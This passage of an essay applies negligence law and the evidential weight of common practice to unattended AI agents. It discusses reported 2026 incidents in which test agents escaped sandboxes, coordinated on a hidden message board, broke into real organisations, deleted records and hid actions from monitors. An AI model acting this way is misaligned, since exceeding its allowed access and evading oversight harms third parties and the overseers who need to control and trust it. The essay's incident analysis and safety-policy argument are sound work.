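"Almost never" is a summary, not a measured rate. Hurwitz and Lu warn that their sample is not comprehensive, and they do not report how often defendants who complied won. Reported decisions also leave out disputes that settled, which may include many where a standard made the outcome obvious. ChatGPT looked for patterns in the cases and wrote the first draft of the survey, which Hurwitz then checked and revised. At least one error remained. A footnote attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to Hand's opinion, where it does not appear. The main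 finding is still credible because it matches the rule that American courts have stated since 1932.

### Where custom counts for more

Medicine is the main exception. A doctor who followed the accepted practice of the profession has usually met the legal standard, because judges and jurors are poorly placed to second-guess clinical decisions.

The English rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam broke both hips during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had given him no relaxant drug and had not fully restrained him, and medical opinion was divided on both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in his field accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital. The rule also protects a practice that only a respectable minority of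 doctors accepts.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords also required that expert support for a practice have a logical basis and that the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected judges to reject a genuine body of medical opinion only rarely, and did not do so in this case.

An American court went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling's eye doctors had treated her for years without testing her for glaucoma, and by the time they tested her, when she was 32, she had already lost much of her sight. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington's supreme court cited *The T.J. Hooper* and held the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

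The relevant figure is the cost of finding one case, rather than the price of one test. If each test costs $5 (an invented price), finding one case among patients under 40 costs about $125,000. That may well be worth paying to save someone's sight, but the court did not calculate it. Few other courts have followed *Helling*, and Washington's legislature tried to restore the professional standard the next year. A precaution that an agent repeats on every run can be expensive for the same reason, while a change to its permissions has only a one-time cost.

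Courts probably won't give people who build or run agents the deference they give doctors. Because AI engineers aren't licensed, Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be less willing to presume that whatever AI companies do is reasonable.

### Clients and strangers

Richard Epstein's *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992) is the best-known academic defence of custom. He argues that courts should defer to custom when the injured person and the defendant had a contract with each other, but not when they were strangers.

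If a precaution costs a software company $40 per client and saves each client $100 in expected losses, the company could charge $60 extra for it and both would gain. Companies that leave the precaution out should lose business until it becomes customary. If a precaution costs $100 and saves only $40, no client will pay enough to cover it, and it won't become customary. The customary level of care is then roughly what companies and clients would have agreed to if they had discussed it. A judge looking back at one accident may know less about the costs than they did.

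This works only if clients understand the risk, can tell which companies take the precaution, and can choose between them. A client who hires a firm to maintain its software may not know that an agent works on the database at night, let alone what the agent has permission to delete. If clients cannot see a custom, a court can learn little from it about what they would accept. The custom may also be too new for competition to have weeded out bad practice.

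Strangers don't meet the main condition. One example is the volunteer whose server broke under thousands of requests from the company's agent. If a limit on requests costs the company $40 and saves people like him $100, it is worth having. But he isn't a customer, so he can't offer to pay more for a safer service or take his business elsewhere. The company would pay for the limit, and the savings would go to him and others like him. Every company in the trade may therefore leave the limit out, which would show only that leaving it out is cheaper for them.

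So the same defense could help somewhat against an informed client but hardly at all against the volunteer, even if both lost data on the same night.

### Applying negligence to AI

Hurwitz and Lu predict that AI standards will first enter lawsuits as evidence. Experts will use them to explain what competent development looks like, and injured people will cite them to show that a precaution was feasible. Courts are unlikely to treat them as the definition of reasonable care, because governments and companies are writing them before there is much experience with accidents. Customs among people who run agents are also too new to reflect many of the lessons from accidents that an older custom may contain.

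In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the judge allowed the company to cite an industry scale of driving automation to show that its system required the driver's full-time supervision. In August 2025 the jury nevertheless ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. The award doesn't show how much weight the jurors gave the scale.

Some scholars want stricter rules than negligence for AI, such as making developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for developers' liability. Ramakrishnan argues that a flexible duty of care suits AI models better than specialised rules because the models can do so many different things. Product liability, for example, may not cover harm from a model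 that a developer uses only internally. Stricter liability could also discourage developers from releasing models whose benefits go largely to other people.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law needs two changes. The law now imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so if a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. He would extend the developer's duty to cases where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, without making the injured person prove what went wrong during development.

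Even with those changes, he sees a danger in relying on lawsuits, because a developer that investigates a new risk and publishes its findings may create evidence against itself. He therefore argues that regulators or independent experts must also check developers' work before harm occurs.

A more specific proposal comes from Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*. Yiheng Yao, of Stanford, wants courts to judge an agent's developer by a "Reasonable Agent Standard" with four requirements:

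- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets a person's confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, costly, legally significant or likely to affect third parties.
- It shows how certain its advice is and where the information came from.
- It checks during long runs that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer or deployer keeps records that nobody can secretly alter.

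In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, and in the end paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Under Yao's standard, the agent would have had to wait until he woke up before agreeing to the sponsorship.

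Yao argues that courts could audit the standard easily, because they would only need to check whether certain features exist. This is also a weakness, because a confirmation prompt can exist without protecting anyone, as the experiment with Anthropic's testers showed. Requiring confirmation is more convincing for rare decisions, such as a sponsorship. The proposal does not bind courts, but an expert witness could use it to explain which precautions were available.

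### The nightly agent on trial

The client's case against the company starts with the contract, which may cap what the company owes or require a certain level of care. A negligence claim also faces the difficulty Ramakrishnan describes. If the court treats deleted records as a purely financial loss, the company may have owed no duty in negligence to prevent it, but the client has a much stronger claim if the court treats them as damaged property.

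If the court finds a duty, the company has to prove the custom it relies on. It could cite Anthropic's usage figures and the fact that auto mode is now a default. But the figures cover sessions and users, not firms, and they leave out scripted runs. The phrase "this way" is also ambiguous. Running an agent overnight behind an automated gate may be common, but the figures don't show how many firms also let it delete live records. If some firms restrict that access, the client can argue, as Hand did, that they were right and the others too slack.

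The client would do best to focus on precautions that were cheap and would clearly have worked. The company could have given the agent a password that let it read live records but not delete them, or held every deletion until morning. It could also have kept backups where the agent couldn't reach them. With the invented figures from earlier, the expected loss behind the gate was $5.51 a night, so spending an hour to change the password, at $60, would pay for itself in eleven nights. The company might answer that some bugs can be fixed only by changing live data. That would justify letting the agent edit a few tables, but hardly letting it delete all of a client's records.

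A claim that someone should have approved each command would be much weaker, because the client has to show that this precaution would probably have prevented the loss. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that had already passed the gate. An engineer on duty who did no better would probably have approved the deletion too. The client would need evidence that this engineer, shown this prompt, would have done better. Hand had similar evidence, because the master of the *Montrose* himself said that a forecast would have changed his course.

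Anthropic's statements help both sides. A company that ignored Anthropic's warnings about auto mode and its advice on live systems would have trouble explaining why. But Anthropic also made the automated gate a default and published evidence that it outperforms people, so the company can fairly say it relied on the best evidence available. That argument defends the company's use of the gate, but not the permissions it gave the agent.

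Foreseeability should be the easiest part of the client's case. The company had to foresee only that an agent able to delete records might delete the wrong ones, not the exact command. Anthropic's severity scale used the deletion of rows from a live database as an example of serious harm. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court held a farmer liable when his haystack caught fire. Neighbours had repeatedly warned him that it might, and his belief that it was safe did not excuse him. A court could treat published warnings about agents like the neighbours' warnings.

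A standard's date would matter, however. Hurwitz and Lu describe a Mississippi case in which a 1975 engineering standard could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. Likewise, Singapore's 2026 framework would be poor evidence of what the company should have known in 2025. It might still help show that a precaution was already technically feasible, since courts have sometimes accepted later standards for that purpose.

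If the company had an internal rule against giving agents access to live data and broke it, the client could use the breach as evidence of carelessness. Missing logs would also count against the company if it controlled the logging and the court accepted Yao's proposal that judges draw an inference against whoever did. In California, the company could not defend itself solely by arguing that the agent had acted on its own, because, according to Yao, a state law known as AB 316 bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI.

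The company might still shift part of the loss. If the client had promised to keep its own copies but hadn't, many courts would reduce the award, as Hand did for the leaking barges. The company could also seek a contribution from the agent's developer. Yao accepts that a user who knowingly switches an agent to autonomous mode may bear more of the fault, which would count against the company here.

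On these facts, the company would probably lose if it let the agent delete live records without a backup, no matter how many other firms did the same. It would have a good chance of winning if its only failing was that nobody approved commands overnight. Proof that it followed recognised standards could help even if it lost, since Hurwitz and Lu found that such proof generally protects defendants from punitive damages.

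### Should compliance be a safe harbour?

Hurwitz and Lu suspect that many AI firms are calling for standards partly to get a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a defendant from liability if it met a specified standard. They warn that standards rarely provide this protection unless a legislature expressly says so. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a company meeting certain official standards has met the Act's requirements, but that presumption does not decide whether the company is liable to someone it injures.

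Their survey includes American rules that give compliance very different effects.

| Effect of compliance | Example | What the injured person can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| The jury doesn't hear about it | Pennsylvania, in strict-liability claims that a product's design is defective | That the product's risks outweigh its usefulness |
| It is evidence of care | Most negligence cases | That reasonable care required more |
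| It creates a presumption against liability | Texas, for vehicles that meet federal safety standards | That the standard did not adequately protect the public |
| It is nearly conclusive | Michigan's rule for approved drugs, in a 2003 decision | That one of the rule's exceptions applies |
| Federal law overrides the claim | A federal car safety standard that deliberately left makers a choice of restraints | Nothing under state law that conflicts with the federal choice |

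Supporters of a safe harbour argue that a firm needs to know in advance which precautions will be enough. Under the ordinary rule, it learns this only after an accident, from jurors who know that something went wrong. A small company may respond by not using agents at all, even for tasks where they would do more good than harm. A safe harbour would also give firms a reason to adopt a standard early. It could ease the problem Ramakrishnan raises if it protected firms that test for dangers and report what they find.

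The main objection is that companies would do no more than the minimum standard requires. Suppose a further precaution would cost a compliant company $50 and prevent $300 in expected losses to other people. A company that has to pay for those losses will take the precaution, but one with complete protection will save the $50 and leave the injured people to bear the $300. The worry is greater for agents than for ladders because the technology changes faster, the standards are newer, and the companies that want protection help write those standards. The volunteer with the broken server has no contract through which to object and probably no seat on the committee that writes the standard.

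A presumption that an injured person can rebut avoids the worst faults of both positions. The company would start with an advantage, as the Texas rule allows, but the client could overcome it by showing that the standard was outdated or did not address the danger that caused the loss. The type of standard matters too. A legislature could reasonably give more weight to proof that the agent's password did not permit deletion than to a certificate showing that the company had a risk-management process, because the certificate would be little evidence of whether the agent could delete a client's records that night.

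## When common practice is evidence of safety

Courts treat common practice as some evidence of reasonable care. A manager choosing settings for the nightly agent has to decide how much it tells her about danger. She might reason that most competent practitioners leave agents unattended, and that they would have stopped if it were dangerous, so it is probably safe. This inference needs five premises:

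1. The practitioners know the risk.
2. They bear the losses, so they have a reason to stop.
3. They judge independently.
4. Failures become known.
5. Conditions stay stable, so past experience still applies.

When all five premises hold, widespread use can be better evidence than any one firm's safety study, because thousands of people have tried the practice and had reason to drop it if it caused harm. But the premises can hold for some of an agent's tasks and not others. The table compares two ways of using the nightly agent.

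| Premise | Letting it edit code on a separate branch | Giving it customer records and open internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Known risk | Developers have seen plenty of broken code | Few firms know how often an agent sends data out |
| Own losses | A bad edit wastes the developer's morning | Customers and strangers bear much of the harm |
| Independent judgement | Each developer sees her own results | Many firms keep a default or copy a settings file |
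| Known failures | Tests fail, or a reviewer notices | A leak may appear only in a log that nobody reads |
| Stable conditions | A new model's edits go through the same tests | A new model may get past a limit that held before |

If most developers let agents edit a branch without asking, that is fairly good evidence that the practice is tolerable. Open internet access being just as common would be much weaker evidence that it is tolerable. Figures on how many sessions run without permission prompts count both practices together.

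The second premise matters because people change their settings in response to losses. A developer who loses her own work to an agent will probably restrict it the next day, but a company may never find out that its agent broke the volunteer's server.

### Eleven judges

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a group can judge better than any of its members. Suppose that *n* people, an odd number, each decide whether a practice is safe. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is the sum, over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of

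C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. If eleven people are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because there is only one judgement.

Even limited copying can remove nearly all the benefit of numbers. Suppose that five of the eleven adopt whatever one vendor recommends, the vendor is right 60% of the time, and the other six decide independently, with the same accuracy. The majority is then right about 62% of the time, only slightly more often than the vendor alone, even though most of the group is still independent.

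The difference between independent and copied votes is larger when everyone agrees, as they seem to when a practice is nearly universal. Suppose the odds that the practice is safe start out even, and each person is right 60% of the time whether it is safe or not. Each independent vote for safety then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Eleven such votes raise them to about 86 to 1, while eleven copies of one vote leave them at 1.5 to 1.

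Condorcet's result reverses when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If a shared misconception means that each person is right only 40% of the time, eleven independent people produce a correct majority only about 25% of the time, and larger groups do worse.

Many developers adopt a common practice for agents out of habit or because it is a vendor's default, without judging whether it is safe. Those who did check often relied on the same vendor's tests, so an error in those tests would mislead all of them. A manager assessing how strongly a practice's popularity indicates safety should count the separate investigations behind it, not the number of users.

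### Clean records and frequent accidents

Personal experience is a poor guide to rare accidents. If an agent causes one accident per 1,000 runs, the chance that a developer has no accidents in 200 runs is 0.999^200, or about 82%. If 10,000 developers each complete 200 runs, they will cause about 2,000 accidents between them, yet about 8,200 of the developers will have had none.

That assumes that developers notice every accident. If they notice only one in ten of the roughly 2,000 accidents, because the rest happen to outsiders or leave no visible trace, about 98% of developers will report a clean record.

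The fourth premise therefore requires people to share reports of their failures. American pilots can report near misses through a confidential system, so an airline can learn about dangers its own crews haven't encountered. Without a similar system, developers mostly hear from the 82%.

### How a warning becomes normal

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines how experts can get used to a danger. It is a history of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had expected that hot gas would not damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough safety margin and a backup ring, and accepted the risk. Later flights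 returned with more damage, and with each safe return the engineers came to see the damage as more ordinary.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather because they feared cold would stop the rings from sealing. They could not prove this with the data they had. Their managers overruled them, and a joint failed the next day.

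Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from safe practice because it has not yet caused an accident. She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, which by then treated the damage as an acceptable risk, and she rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. She also described structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work can keep decision-makers from seeing the significance of what others know.

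The same thing could happen with the nightly agent. One morning the engineer is ill and the company merges the agent's code unread. Nothing breaks, so it skips the review again on a busy Friday, and by spring the review has stopped without anyone deciding to end it. A few months without problems are far too little evidence that the review was unnecessary.

### What OpenAI noticed before July

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented test of these ideas. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to May. In training runs for several research models, agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May.

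On 4 July, heavy agent activity brought down an internal software service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, closed one known weakness and later rebuilt the service, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' message board, which the leaders of the response did not know about, but agents had created another by 8 July.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model attacks a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Some of them broke into Hugging Face to look for answers.

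OpenAI had assumed that the sandbox would contain the models because its staff had tested it. To measure what the models could do without the safeguards used on its customers' agents, the company had left those safeguards out. It also did not use its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, during these tests. OpenAI says it had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work.

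Hugging Face lost a limited amount of private data and credentials for its internal messaging platform. Agents also took control of an application run by a customer of another company, Modal, and later took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack a day later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

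Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The published facts fit structural secrecy better than the normalisation of deviance. The people who restarted the tests in July were not those who saw the messages in May, and there is no evidence that they knew about the behaviour and had come to accept it.

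The habit of testing without the usual safeguards is closer to what Vaughan described. There was a good reason for it, as there was for the decisions about the rings. It may well have been reasonable when models were too weak to break out, but OpenAI kept doing it as the models improved. The fifth premise failed here, because years of uneventful tests on weaker models provided little evidence about this one.

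Outsiders have checked only part of this history. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on a total of six days' work at OpenAI for METR, with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of the earlier warnings, which matters most for judging OpenAI's habits, comes from OpenAI.

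### One contractor and four laboratories

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Anthropic began searching its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks an invented company to find a hidden piece of data. Irregular, a security-testing firm, had built the exercises. Anthropic believed that they had no internet access and told Claude so, but Irregular's machines were connected to the internet.

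Claude took credentials from one organisation that shared its name with the invented target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic said in a later assessment that the model also deleted records. In another exercise, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. In the remaining exercise, it got into an unrelated company's application. Nobody was monitoring the runs in real time, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

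Irregular also worked for Anthropic's competitors. It told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website in the same way, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. Meta disclosed its case the next day. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from all three companies had compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, during another supposedly offline test by Irregular. Google said that this did no harm to them, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

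| Model's developer | Who ran the test | Internet access | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | Restricted, but agents got out | Hugging Face announced an attack; OpenAI later traced it to its agents |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Open by mistake | Anthropic searched old records |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Open by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI |
| Meta | Irregular | Open by mistake | Meta disclosed it after Anthropic's announcement |
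| Google | Irregular | Open by mistake | The press reported it |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers |

Before July, four leading laboratories trusted the same kind of test, but their agreement was weak evidence of safety because all four depended on the network settings of one firm, Irregular. Suppose that a laboratory which tested the connection itself had a 60% chance of finding it open. If all four had tested independently, the chance that at least one found it open would have been 97%, compared with 60% if they had all relied on a single, equally good check by Irregular.

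Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the later disclosures stem from the issue Anthropic first reported, and that this issue arose from a single test scenario. That account looks too narrow, because Anthropic's July report describes three different scenarios. But if Irregular is right about a common cause, that is another reason not to treat the laboratories as independent.

The contractor, Irregular, doesn't explain every incident. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) points out that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face break-in or in a separate incident with the Chinese model Kimi. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately turned on internet access to make its tests realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its agents then took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people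 and organisations. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two of them involving its own model.

In most of these cases, the testers reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities and relied on a boundary to keep the models' actions inside the exercise. OpenAI and Anthropic used a technical boundary, while the institute told its agents which systems they could attack. Testers can all accept the same good argument for removing safeguards without each checking that the boundary works.

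Google's one reassurance is that Gemini stopped in all three cases after recognising that the companies were real. One of Anthropic's models had also stopped, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same session, it continued the attack most of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. Three cases are too few to rule out luck for Gemini.

These incidents don't measure the danger of ordinary unattended work, because the models were told to attack something and lacked their usual safeguards, while the nightly agent is told to fix bugs. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in normal use. But the incidents do show that practitioners can misunderstand their own systems. Some of the best-informed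 people in the field wrongly believed for months that their agents could not reach the internet.

### How long the failures stayed hidden

During cybersecurity testing, Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and the earliest of the cases that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April. A manager who asked the laboratories about such accidents in early July would probably still have heard of none. Anthropic's first search missed a January break-in, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

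The accidents were hard to find partly because they were rare. Irregular says they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's count was six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read the records of 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of its test records after the tests had ended.

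Irregular argues that such logs are full of suspicious activity by design, which makes real trouble hard to spot. That is true, but spotting it is a large part of what clients pay for. Justin Elze, a security executive quoted by The Record, called the explanation confusing because "this is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

Disclosure also depended on what each company thought outsiders needed to know. Google confirmed its case only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Google had decided it didn't need to go public because Gemini's safety mechanisms had worked, Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports. But an incident stopped by the last safeguard is a near miss, and other laboratories could learn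 from it without anyone getting hurt.

Other incidents from the summer surfaced even later. One in June involving Australia's Medicare portal became public only in September. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. OpenAI found no sign that they had disclosed anything private. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

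A published account of a failure can mislead people about its cause. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since Claude had written that it believed the targets were simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. A firm that read only the first report would have checked its network settings and might have looked no further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent investigations into root causes, which could take weeks or months.

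### Pauses, repairs and restarts

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also reports that human reviewers had dismissed some accurate warnings about faulty training exercises as false alarms, which is an ordinary way for people to come to treat warnings as normal.

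Anthropic now has software that monitors high-risk runs as they happen, blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must verify the isolation before every test and check that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed its internal and external cybersecurity tests and most of the paused training, but some high-risk exercises had not yet been reviewed.

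OpenAI has paused training twice and expects to have to do so again. After the July break-in it suspended reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, and it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It paused again in September, after another model reached the internet. During that pause OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and the agents escaped from sandboxes and got online through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports.

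Both companies were therefore back at work well before December, with more monitoring than they had in June. It is harder to tell whether that monitoring is enough. In October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

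Anthropic's own tests show that a monitor can miss harmful actions too. Its new live monitors reliably caught replays of the company's incidents, but a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package because the model kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated.

### In defence of common practice

Common practice can still be evidence of safety, because people who use a tool every day often learn things they could not put in a report. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. For example, an engineer may keep agents away from an old database because something always goes wrong there, without being able to say why. If many engineers avoid the same thing, a manager should be slow to overrule them just because none of them has a written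 argument.

Tacit knowledge takes time and feedback to build. Carpenters see quickly when a joint fails, and wood behaves much as it did last year. People who supervise agents may get a new model every month and never hear about the worst mistakes. Their instincts about bad code are probably more reliable than their instincts about leaks, because they are more likely to find out when code is bad.

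Common practice also shows that a precaution is feasible. Anthropic restarted outside testing with stricter isolation and live monitoring within six weeks of stopping it. Another laboratory can hardly call these measures impossible, though it can still argue that they are too burdensome for what they prevent.

Another defence is that the laboratories corrected themselves. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to start its search on 23 July. Anthropic found its three incidents the next day and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later. Few regulators could have moved that fast. Irregular has since cut off internet access in its tests, according to Semafor.

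But the correction began when Hugging Face, an outside victim, noticed the attack and announced it. The organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing, and without Hugging Face the laboratories might have carried on. Correction after an accident also does little for the people whose records the accident exposed. It works best for small, frequent and visible failures, and worst for rare disasters.

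### A floor, but not a sufficient standard

Common practice can serve as a minimum, meaning a firm should do at least what careful firms usually do unless it has a good reason not to. It can also serve as a sufficient standard, meaning a firm has done enough if it does what others do. The evidence supports the first use much better than the second.

Treating common practice as a minimum standard requires only the modest assumption that other firms had some reason to pay for a precaution. If most companies keep backups beyond their agents' reach, a company without them should be able to explain why, even if nobody has calculated how much harm backups prevent. Treating common practice as sufficient requires all five premises of the inference, because it assumes that practitioners would have noticed and fixed anything seriously wrong. In the first half of 2026, a laboratory could have followed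 common practice by hiring the same respected contractor as its rivals and telling its model that it was offline, and still have broken into a stranger's database.

The minimum standard should consist of precautions that firms commonly take. If most firms isolate their agents from live records, that is a reason for others to do the same. But a precaution shouldn't be left out just because most firms skip it. If most firms don't cap their agents' requests to outside sites, for example, they may be saving money at the volunteer's expense.

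A firm should also be free to drop a common precaution if it has something better. Until 2026, coding agents usually needed a person to approve each command, but that check caught about one dangerous command in seven. The company with the nightly agent can reasonably drop the approval prompts if it limits the agent's access instead and tests those limits. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that even someone who follows every existing rule may feel that "you probably need new best practices".
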